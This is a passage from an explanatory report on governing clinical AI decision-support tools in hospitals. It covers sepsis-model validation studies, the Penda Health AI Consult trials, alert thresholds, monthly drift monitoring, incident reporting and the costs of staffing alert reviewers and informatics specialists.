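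The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation for the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to recognise sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of a calculation error, so a hospital that only checked Epic's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

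Michigan's result did not hold everywhere either. Tuttle and colleagues cite external tests of the same model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. This variation is a strong reason for testing a model where it will be used.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on their own records and that it uses a published clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems:

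| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

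The new version performed better than the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. About three-quarters or more of the new version's alerts were still false. The model did better where most sepsis began before patients reached a ward, and worse at the two specialist referral centres. The study did not measure whether patients benefited.

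The table's last row is easy to overlook. The model can't score patients reliably in the first hour, before a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of the total. A specialist who reports only the 60% to the accountable owner overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches.

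### A silent run on local patients

In a silent run, or shadow mode, the tool scores real patients as they come in, but clinicians don't see the scores. The specialist later compares the scores with what happened to the patients. A silent run takes longer than testing on old records, but it reveals problems that are easy to miss in old records, which are tidier than live ones. Examples include laboratory results that arrive an hour late, patients who never get a score, and a ward that enters its vital signs at the end of the shift.

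It also gives a less biased result than testing after launch. Once physicians can see an alert, it may prompt them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis, so an alert can increase the chance that it is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, because staff at all four systems were seeing the alerts. The researchers were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version went live.

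The length of the run depends on the number of cases, not patients. With 100 sepsis cases, the hospital can estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. In the four health systems, 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, so 100 cases would take about 3,000 stays. A large hospital might need a month, but a small one might need a year, so it makes sense for the small one to pool results with neighbouring hospitals that use the same tool. Checking performance separately in a subgroup, such as pregnant patients, takes longer still.

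### Choosing the threshold and designing the message

Hospitals can't copy each other's thresholds. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed many more cases. Catching the same share of cases also takes more work at some hospitals than at others. Based on the published sensitivity, specificity and sepsis rates, a threshold that catches 60% of cases would flag about 19 of every 100 patients at Michigan and about 5 at MetroHealth.

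*Transforming sepsis management* similarly says that a hospital needs to know sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold it would use, because the AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. The specialist's job is to put these figures in terms the owner can use to make a decision, such as "this setting means nine calls a night and two missed cases a week".

Repeated alerts make the burden worse. If staff answered every alert from Epic's new version, they would check 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeats. This reduces the number of alerts but can't make them more accurate, and a long pause can block an important alert, as happened in the Boston simulation.

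The design of the message matters because clinicians spend little time on it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system whose inpatient staff saw 53,106 pop-ups a month and spent about 71 hours on them, or roughly five seconds each. A message read that quickly should start with the patient's problem and the suggested action, and leave the explanation for those who want it.

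Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, went through several designs for AI Consult, a language-model adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. AI Consult's users are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and complete a supervised internship before seeing patients on their own. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks the record whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up appears when the clinician must acknowledge the advice before continuing.

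Some problems were hard to foresee. Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Before the designers added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Red alerts about incomplete patient histories appeared far too often, so Penda relaxed that standard but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, and the clinician got stuck in a loop of pop-ups.

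### Training users at Penda

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The tool ran in shadow mode for the other half. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of those visits.

In the first month, clinicians got little encouragement after their initial training. They often left the problems flagged by red alerts uncorrected, and the tool's final rating was still red in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, found that they were mostly sound, and started what it called active deployment. A respected clinician at each clinic became a peer champion who coached colleagues every week. Managers told clinicians how often their visits were "left in red" and how they compared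 with their peers, and praised those who did well. Teaching sessions used real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert.

The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reductions in errors, compared with clinicians who didn't have the tool, also changed:

| Type of error | First month | After active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
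| History-taking | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Tests ordered | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (interval −6% to 17%) | 16% fewer (interval 7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (interval −3% to 11%) | 13% fewer (interval 7% to 18%) |

The share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to just under 50%, or one fewer for every 14 visits. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, avoiding some mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the tool's first rating was red fell from 45% to 35%.

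The difference between the two columns may not be due to the champions alone, because other things changed too. During the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had slowed down because so many people were using it. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and the team adjusted the alerts. Clinicians had also had a month's practice. No clinic got the faster tool without a champion, so the study can't separate these effects. The confidence intervals for diagnosis and treatment also overlap. The coaching didn't reach everyone, and the clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end.

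Clinicians who rightly ignore a bad alert also score worse on the "left in red" measure. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red and 34% of those left in green, so the alerts were informative, but they found no such error in about a third of the red visits. Publicly praising people who clear their alerts could therefore encourage automation bias. Penda was right to check the alerts' quality before pushing staff to follow them.

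The raters saw only the written records, and two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The later trial of AI Consult

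A trial with patient outcomes as its main measure followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to hospital or a missed diagnosis.

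Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. The results make a benefit that large unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

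The records improved when clinicians had the tool. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the same was true of the treatment plan. An expert panel also reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and rated it safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. But clinicians fully followed that advice only 19.5% of the time and ignored it altogether 23.2% of the time. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were not justified.

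The researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to see what happened in routine care, so more coaching could plausibly have increased use. It is unclear whether more use would have helped patients, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. Some benefits may also be too rare or too slow to appear in a 14-day count. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer a baby whose heart murmur turned out to be a congenital defect. Missing such a defect would count as a failure only if someone discovered it within two weeks.

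### What facilitators and champions can and can't do

Researchers have studied similar roles outside AI for longer. A practice facilitator is usually an outsider who works with a primary care practice for months to change its routines. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Practice Facilitation Within Primary Care Settings* (Baskerville, Liddy and Hogg, 2012) combined 23 studies and found that practices with a facilitator were 2.76 times as likely to adopt evidence-based guidelines (interval 2.18 to 3.43). The effect was smaller when each facilitator worked with more practices.

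The evidence on clinical champions, colleagues who promote a change, is weaker. *The Effectiveness of Champions in Implementing Innovations in Health Care* (Santos et al., 2022) reviewed 35 studies. Organisations with champions tended to use an innovation more, but findings on patient outcomes were mixed or scarce. Most of the studies recorded only whether there was a champion, not what the champion did.

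These findings support giving users a person to ask, and they fit what happened at Penda. However, a facilitator usually promotes something already known to help patients, such as checking blood pressure, so more patients benefit when more practices do it. An AI tool is right about some patients and wrong about others, and it may get worse after an update. Wider use helps only if users also learn when to reject its advice. A champion who has spent months persuading colleagues to trust a tool may also be slow to tell them that it has stopped working.

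Training has to cover more than how to operate the tool. AHRQ recommends teaching clinicians a tool's known limitations, when to rely on it, when to question it and how to step in when its output conflicts with their own judgment. A good exercise is to show users six past alerts from their own ward, two of them wrong, and ask what they would do about each. New and temporary staff need the training too, or within a year many of the people receiving the alerts will never have had it. Training alone is not much protection, given how far planted errors misled physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course.

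### Four figures to check every month

After launch, the specialist can learn most of what matters from a few figures. Alerts per 100 patients is the number of patients with at least one alert for every 100 the tool scored. The share overridden is the proportion of alerts that clinicians dismiss. The specialist should calculate positive predictive value each month, overall and for separate groups of patients. The specialist also needs a list of patients who had the condition but no alert, because the other figures don't show these missed cases.

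Overrides are the hardest to interpret. A physician may dismiss a sepsis alert because it is wrong, or because it is right and treatment has already begun. Offering two buttons, "not sepsis" and "already treating", takes the user no extra effort and makes the override figure far more useful.

The invented hospital below has 2,000 patients a month, of whom 1,500 are medical and 500 surgical. In April its surgeons start giving most patients a steroid to prevent nausea after operations. Steroids raise the white blood cell count, which the sepsis tool treats as a sign of infection.

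| Month | Alerts per 100 patients | Overridden | Correct, all patients | Correct, medical | Correct, surgical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10.0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| February | 10.0 | 61% | 20% | 20% | 9 of 48 (19%) |
| March | 10.3 | 60% | 21% | 21% | 11 of 52 (21%) |
| April | 11.2 | 63% | 18% | 21% | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| May | 12.3 | 67% | 16% | 20% | 10 of 95 (11%) |
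| June | 13.0 | 70% | 15% | 20% | 9 of 111 (8%) |

The drift is much clearer in the surgical column than in the overall figures, where April and May could pass for bad luck. Surgical alerts have more than doubled without any more sepsis being found, while the figures for medical patients have not changed.

The number of alerts is the earliest warning sign. In April, 10 of the 74 alerts were correct, which could be chance, since a result that poor would occur in about one month in ten if the true rate were 20%. But a jump from about 50 surgical alerts to 74 would almost never happen by chance. The count is also available on the first day of the next month, whereas confirming who had sepsis can take weeks.

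A stop rule sets out in advance which results should lead to a pause. This hospital's rule might have three parts:

- Investigate if alerts per 100 patients in any large group move more than a quarter away from normal.
- Pause alerts for a group if fewer than 12% are correct for two months in a row.
- Pause the whole tool immediately if scores stop arriving, or if a fault has hidden an alert about a patient who came to harm.

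The 12% comes from the nurses, who said they could examine at most about eight patients to find one case. Under this rule, the specialist starts asking the surgical wards what has changed as soon as April's count is in, and should hear about the steroid within days. If not, the alerts for surgical patients stop after June, and nurses screen those patients by the hospital's ordinary method. The alerts continue for medical patients because the tool works for them.

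For small groups, a month's figures are mostly noise. If only 12 alerts a month concern patients over 90, the specialist should combine several months before drawing conclusions. Imaging tools need their own audits, because the radiologist's report provides a second opinion on every scan.

### Faults that nobody notices

Many faults are simple breakages rather than gradual drift. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four such faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The faults affected alerts generated by fixed rules. The researchers used the pattern of alerts before and after each fault to estimate how many there should have been.

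| What went wrong | Effect | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart drug amiodarone got a new internal code, but the rule still looked for the old one | About 9,800 missing reminders to test thyroid function | Over three years | A demonstration to other researchers failed |
| Someone apparently edited the wrong rule | About 177,000 missing reminders to test two-year-olds for lead | 850 days | Researchers drew graphs of past alerts |
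| A software upgrade disrupted many rules | About 859,000 surplus alerts | About three days | Users complained at once |
| A drug-classification service failed after a restart | About 70,000 surplus reminders to prescribe drugs that prevent clots | 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

The number of patients affected is far lower than these figures, because the same patient can trigger a reminder many times. But the faults differed strikingly in how long they lasted. A doctor will phone the IT department when a healthy two-month-old boy's record fills up with suggestions for mammograms and cholesterol tests, but not when a reminder never appears.

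A monthly count of reminders would have revealed the lead-testing fault, because those reminders stopped abruptly. It might not have revealed the amiodarone fault, because patients already taking the drug kept the old code and the reminder applied only after a year of treatment, so the count fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. To detect this, a specialist would have needed to test the reminder on a made-up patient record with the drug's new code and more than a year of treatment, or compare the count with the number of people taking the drug.

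Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers. All but two had seen at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds saw one at least once a year. Upgrades to the records software and changes to data codes were the most common causes, with 18 mentions each. The respondents were a small group of volunteers from a mailing list, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found the same kinds of fault across different organisations and records systems. Machine-learning tools use the same codes and data feeds, and often many more of them, so they are very likely to have these faults too.

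### Reporting incidents

Monitoring finds patterns, but one serious failure may not alter any monthly figure. For that the hospital depends on staff reporting what they saw. A useful report includes:

- the patient, the date and the exact time
- the tool's name and version, and what it displayed, ideally as a screenshot
- the information that was in the patient's record at that moment
- what the clinician did, and whether they had seen the output
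- what happened to the patient, and whether the same thing could happen to others

The screenshot matters because many tools recalculate their scores as new results arrive. By the next morning, the screen may show a high score for a patient whose score was low when the physician made the decision.

The report should go to the patient safety manager, who passes it to the accountable owner and the specialist the same day. The specialist checks whether other patients are at risk, and the owner decides whether to pause the tool. The hospital should also tell the vendor, since other hospitals may have the same fault. If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death, US hospitals must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. A prediction model inside the records software may not be registered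 as a device, and a hospital could then easily conclude that it doesn't need to tell anyone outside about the problem.

Even when staff report an error, the report often doesn't show whether AI contributed to it. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that used AI for *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to tell.

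This happens for several reasons. The person writing the report may not know that AI was involved, for example when a tool has moved a scan down the reading list. The form may list "delayed treatment" and "wrong diagnosis" but have no category for software. When a tool fails to give an alert, the person reporting has nothing to describe. And because a clinician usually makes the final decision, the event looks like that clinician's mistake.

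AHRQ suggests adding AI categories to incident forms and training risk managers to recognise how AI can contribute to harm or hide its source. A new category helps only if the reporter thinks to tick it, so the form should also offer "don't know", and the specialist should follow up those answers. Better still, the reporting software could automatically list every tool that had processed the patient's data that day. The specialist can also take each serious case of missed sepsis and look up what the tool had calculated.

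### Updates and retirement

Since upgrades cause so many faults, the specialist needs to hear about them in advance and test the tool afterwards. The easiest test is a set of invented patients with known right answers. It should include patients who ought not to trigger an alert and cover rules that nobody meant to change. When someone altered the lead-testing rule at Brigham and Women's, staff had no routine check of this kind, and the change log they kept by hand had no record of the edit.

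Even closely monitored systems can have small errors. During the AI Consult trial, an incorrect setting briefly gave the tool to some clinicians in the comparison group, affecting 45 visits before staff corrected it. Language-model advisers carry another risk because a developer can replace the underlying model without changing what clinicians see on the screen. The specialist should treat a new model as a new tool and test it on a few hundred past cases before clinicians see its advice.

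During a major update, a hospital can run the old and new versions side by side. When the four health systems switched to Epic's new sepsis model, they kept the old one running silently, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. Keeping the new version silent until it had been shown to work would have been safer, but the researchers say that testing both silently wasn't possible because staff relied on the alerts.

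Hospitals are less good at retiring tools. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model. A tool should have a review date from the day it goes into use. Good reasons to retire it include a better replacement, a change in treatment that makes its advice pointless, or alerts that almost nobody acts on. The specialist then has to tell users, remove the tool from written procedures, make sure no other software depends on its scores, and keep its records in case of a later claim.

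*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes "Clickbusters", a mass clean-up of alerts that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville tried in 2020. Volunteers chose alerts to review and competed for points and a golden mouse trophy. The hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of them, and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work.

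Each volunteer followed ten steps, which included reading the comments users left when dismissing the alert, contacting the people who received it most, checking the medical evidence and testing any change before release. The programme's sponsors or clinical committees decided whether to make the changes that volunteers recommended (VUMC, 2022). In two rounds of about three months, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, switched off 10 and left 32 alone. One team replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a small marker beside the reading.

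This cut alerts by about 71,000 a week, or 15%, after adjusting for changes in alerts that nobody had touched. More than half of that reduction, 40,813 a week, came from switching off one unnecessary alert about chronic care, which a primary care physician with no certificate in building alerts had identified. A specialist with limited time should therefore start with the few alerts that appear most often.

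The programme took moderate effort, with three leaders spending about 120 hours preparing it and participants spending from 2 hours to more than 20. But Vanderbilt already had 70 clinicians trained to build content in its records system, and McCoy and colleagues accept that a hospital without such staff would find the programme harder to run. A children's hospital in Tennessee got a larger reduction by concentrating on one type of alert. It cut interruptive warnings about drug interactions by 40%, according to *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*, partly by using patients' data to filter out irrelevant ones.

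McCoy and colleagues counted alerts and clicks, not injuries or deaths, so they can't say whether patients were safer afterwards. Fewer useless alerts should leave clinicians more attention for the rest, and the time saved is worthwhile in itself. But a clean-up can also remove an alert that occasionally prevented a serious error. An alert that clinicians accept once in 200 times may be one of those, so the specialist should review the few times someone acted on it before switching it off.

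## Deciding whether to create the role, staffing it and testing it

The main obstacle to hiring alert reviewers is often the cost of covering nights and weekends. One tool may send too few alerts to keep a reviewer busy, but the alerts arrive at all hours. A decision support specialist is easier to afford, because most of the work can wait for normal working hours and one person can look after several tools.

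### Questions to answer before hiring a reviewer

A silent run can answer the first two questions in this table before the hospital hires anyone.

| Question | A reviewer may help if | Try something else first if |
|---|---|---|
| How many alerts are there? | They interrupt treating clinicians several times a shift | There are two or three a day, which an existing nurse can absorb |
| How many are right? | Between about one in ten and one in two | Nearly all are right, so clinicians should get them directly, or almost none are |
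| How fast must someone act? | Hours remain after the alert | Minutes remain |
| Who has authority to act? | The reviewer can summon a response team or reach a physician | The reviewer can only leave advice, or no responder is free |
| Could a better threshold or message do the job? | The missing information is in the notes or at the bedside | Many alerts are repeats, or concern patients already under treatment |

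The cut-offs are judgements, because no trial has tested them. The authority question matters most. If no nurse or physician is free to see the patient, the hospital should spend the money on a responder.

### The staffing arithmetic

This example uses an invented hospital that admits 20,000 adults a year, of whom 4% (800) deteriorate. That rate is plausible, since *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* gives an expected range of 2% to 6% for ward patients who die or move to intensive care. The tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and each patient triggers at most one alert. It correctly flags 480 patients and wrongly flags 1,920, so its positive predictive value is 20%.

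At 15 minutes each, reviewing these 2,400 alerts takes 600 hours a year. A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year after leave and training, so this is 0.35 of a post. But keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes about 5.2 posts, because a year has 8,760 hours. Whoever is on duty would get an alert every 3.7 hours on average and spend 7% of the time reviewing.

The 15 minutes is also an assumption. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* uses a published estimate of 11.3 minutes of staff time for each heart-monitor alert that needed no action. Correct alerts should take longer, because the reviewer has to phone someone and follow up. The study puts staff time at $52.71 an hour, including benefits, for a mix of nurses, medical assistants and more senior practitioners. At that rate, 600 hours of reviewing costs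 about $32,000, and round-the-clock cover costs about $460,000, or $192 per alert. Critical-care nurses would probably cost more.

The cheapest solution is to give the alerts to someone who is already on duty at night, such as a rapid response nurse. The work would take about an hour and 40 minutes a day, and the hospital would have to protect that time.

Another option is to review alerts only during office hours. *A Retrospective Observational Study of Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* describes a central nursing station where staff watched readings from wearable sensors only on weekday day shifts, to save money. If shifts last eight hours and alerts arrive evenly through the week, 76% of them arrive when nobody is at the station. Ward staff then need a separate procedure for those hours and need to know when it applies.

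Suppose that this hospital's reviewers pass on 90% of the correct alerts and 25% of the false ones:

| | Correct | False | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by the tool | 480 | 1,920 | 2,400 | 20% |
| Passed on to clinicians | 432 | 480 | 912 | 47% |
| Stopped by reviewers | 48 | 1,440 | 1,488 | 3% |

Clinicians get 62% fewer alerts, and nearly half of the alerts they get are correct. But they are no longer warned about 48 patients who are deteriorating, in addition to the 320 the tool never flagged.

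### Trying a better threshold or message first

Together, the tool and the reviewers alert clinicians to 54% of the patients who deteriorate (432 of 800) and 2.5% of those who don't (480 of 19,200). A specialist can check how close the tool alone would come to this at a higher threshold. If its specificity were 93% at the threshold where it catches 54% of cases, it would send 1,344 false alerts, 864 more than clinicians get with reviewers. At $460,000 a year, the reviewers would cost about $530 for each false alert they prevented. If the tool's specificity at that threshold were 97.5%, their filtering would add nothing. They could still be worth hiring to follow patients up, but the hospital should then choose and judge them on that work.

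RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital system, sends deterioration alerts straight to rapid response teams without a reviewer. Before the rollout, a committee at its main hospital checked how often the alerts fired and whether they concerned the right patients, and corrected the tool's oversensitivity, according to Becker's Hospital Review. RWJBarnabas also blocks an alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). A reviewer would otherwise spend time removing these alerts.

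Among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the change, and the adjusted odds of death were 18% lower. Response teams saw 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Because the study compared patients before and after the change, other improvements may have contributed, and the researchers credit a combination of measures that included staff training. The result is still a good reason to fix the message before paying for reviewers.

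### Sharing reviewers between hospitals

Because a reviewer at the invented hospital is idle for most of the shift, several hospitals could share one. The limit is how long alerts wait when the reviewer is busy. If alerts arrive at random and every review takes 15 minutes, the average wait is:

Average wait = 15 minutes × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewer spends reviewing. For hospitals the size of the invented one, the results are:

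| Hospitals sharing one reviewer | Posts per hospital | Time spent reviewing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 7% | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | 1.3 | 27% | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 0.6 | 55% | 9 minutes |
| 12 | 0.4 | 82% | 35 minutes |

Eight hospitals could share a reviewer for about $58,000 each. Twelve would need a second reviewer during the busiest hours, because the waits would otherwise be long enough to matter for sepsis. Actual waits would be longer than estimated because real alerts cluster, for instance when the morning's blood results arrive.

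Kaiser's remote nurses show that hospitals can share reviewers on a large scale. The programme handled about 16,000 alerts a year for 21 hospitals, around the clock (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*). That is about two alerts per hospital per day, far too few for each hospital to employ its own reviewers. Kaiser also had to standardise how its hospitals staffed their response teams, so that a remote nurse could expect the same help at each one. Independent hospitals would find it harder to agree on a common standard.

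A shared centre can give some tasks to staff who aren't nurses. *The organization of virtual care centers* describes Dutch centres for monitoring patients at home, where a front office deals with non-medical alerts before they reach clinical staff. One participant pointed out that a patient who can't install an app needs someone trained in installing apps rather than a nurse.

The main risk is that the reviewer and the ward staff don't know each other. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who takes instructions from a remote nurse without ever learning that person's name or location. Their report, for the AI Now Institute, is strongly critical of the AI industry, but this problem is plausible and easy to reduce. Reviewers can give their names and a callback number, and spend a few shifts on the wards they cover. They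 also need access to each hospital's records and, in the United States, a licence valid in the patient's state.

### Job descriptions, pay and training

Hospitals usually recruit alert reviewers from among their critical-care nurses. Specialist and coordinator posts are more varied, as four advertisements show: UAB Medicine (2025), a large academic centre in Alabama; Brown University Health's *Sr Clinical Informaticist* (2025), in Rhode Island; Virtual Vocations' *RN Clinical Decision Support Informaticist*, for an unnamed company; and Hillsboro Area Hospital's *Clinical Informatics Specialist*, in Illinois.

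| Employer and post | Main work | Entry requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UAB Medicine, AI governance and operations coordinator | Enforce AI policies, catalogue tools, oversee risk checks, train users | Bachelor's degree in computing, health informatics or similar; five years' technical experience |
| Brown University Health, senior clinical informaticist | Evaluate and improve decision-support tools; connect clinical departments with IT | Master's degree or graduate certificate; five years in healthcare, three of them as a clinician or analyst |
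| Virtual Vocations, nurse informaticist | Design and refine decision-support tools | Associate degree, clinical qualification and three years' clinical experience |
| Hillsboro Area Hospital, informatics specialist | Troubleshoot, support users, organise training, enter data | Clinical, IT or related background; experience preferred |

UAB Medicine offered $94,375 to $153,355 a year. Hillsboro offered $20.41 to $50.50 an hour, or roughly $42,000 to $105,000 a year full-time. MedMatch's *Clinical Systems & AI Lead*, a Michigan post that combines managing electronic records with running AI pilots, pays $70,000 to $95,000. Clinical informatics specialists in the United States earned an average of $103,597 in June 2026, according to ZipRecruiter's *Clinical Informatics Specialist Jobs (NOW HIRING)* (2026). University of San Diego's *Healthcare Informatics Jobs and Salaries* gives $163,000 for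 a nurse, physician or pharmacist with advanced informatics training. Job boards mix very different posts, and universities that sell degrees may favour high salary figures, so a hospital should also ask nearby hospitals what they pay.

People can enter this work in several ways. A nurse can move from the ward into decision support and take a graduate certificate later. The University of California's *Clinical Informatics Specialist 1* is the lowest of five grades and is open to people with limited experience. Community Health System accepts four years in healthcare in place of a bachelor's degree for one informatics post, whereas UAB Medicine doesn't accept experience in place of the degree. Physicians can seek board certification in clinical informatics or join a "builder" programme that teaches them to modify the records system.

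A hospital will probably learn more about applicants from a practical test than from a certificate. It could give applicants for a specialist post six months of alert figures that contain a fault and ask what they would check first. Applicants for a reviewer post could read a patient's record and then phone a colleague playing an impatient physician.

UAB Medicine's coordinator enforces policies, escalates problems and coordinates interventions, but the advertised duties don't include pausing a tool. A hospital that borrows this job description should add the authority to pause tools, appoint a deputy and set a fixed number of hours for each tool.

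Technology companies are filling some of the gap. *The new job behind healthcare AI* (Diaz, 2026) reports on "forward-deployed engineers", who fit AI into clinical work at OpenAI, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic. A vendor's engineer can repair a data feed faster than anyone at the hospital, but shouldn't judge whether the vendor's tool is good enough to keep.

### New posts or retrained staff

Hospital executives disagree about whether AI calls for new roles. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Who will lead hospitals into the age of AI?*, John Potts of Main Line Health in Pennsylvania sees a "clear need for new roles like physician-algorithm specialists". The best argument for such a role is that few people can judge both a model's error rates and a patient's illness, and those who can are usually busy with other work.

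Deepti Pandita of the University of California, Irvine, would rather train current leaders, which keeps people who already know the hospital. Neal Chawla of WakeMed in North Carolina is placing informatics staff in every specialty, none of whom specialise in AI. Benjamin Slovis of Temple University Hospital is sceptical of new roles and urges junior physicians to get certified and join governance committees.

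Small hospitals have trouble affording these roles. Bonnie Boles of Tanner Health in Georgia says that "employing teams of AI scientists isn't feasible for us", and favours a chief AI officer who understands healthcare. Potts also accepts that smaller systems may never be able to afford his specialists. In *The newest member of the health system C-suite?*, Siwicki interviews Tom O'Neil, a consultant who also supports chief AI officers and argues that IT departments can't oversee AI alone. But a chief AI officer without staff would have to do the monthly checks personally, which would make the checks expensive.

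The workload can settle part of this dispute. Suppose that monitoring a tool takes eight hours a month and testing its annual update takes another 75 hours, for a total of 171 hours a year. A hospital with ten tools has enough work to fill a 1,700-hour post and can justify hiring someone. A hospital with three needs less than a third of a post, so it should train someone it already employs.

Retraining an existing employee fails if they keep all their old duties, as the AI² coordinator in South Australia did. A hospital that is unsure could give an employee fixed hours for the role for six months, have them log the time each tool takes, and then decide whether to advertise a post.

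Small organisations can also share a specialist. Strategic Radiology's *Director of AI Analytics & Governance* alone serves a national coalition of independent radiology practices. The director runs a registry of how AI tools perform across the practices and passes on lessons from safety events. Because each practice has small numbers, a fault that causes one missed case at each of ten sites is much easier to see in the combined data. Each practice still needs someone on site who can pause a tool.

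### Why one hospital can seldom prove that it saves lives

The number of patients a trial needs depends on the two death rates it has to tell apart, *p₁* and *p₂*:

Patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Suppose 10% of patients with alerts die and a reviewer lowers this to 8.4%, the 16% relative reduction that Kaiser saw. The trial would then need about 5,100 patients with alerts in each group. The invented hospital would take over four years to enroll them, and by then it would probably have changed the tool, the staff and the treatment.

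Even that is optimistic, because Kaiser's figure was for a whole programme. If the reviewer alone lowered the death rate from 10% to 9.5%, the trial would need about 55,000 patients per group, and the hospital would take 46 years to finish it. A fall in the hospital's death rate in the first year after it hires reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they caused it.

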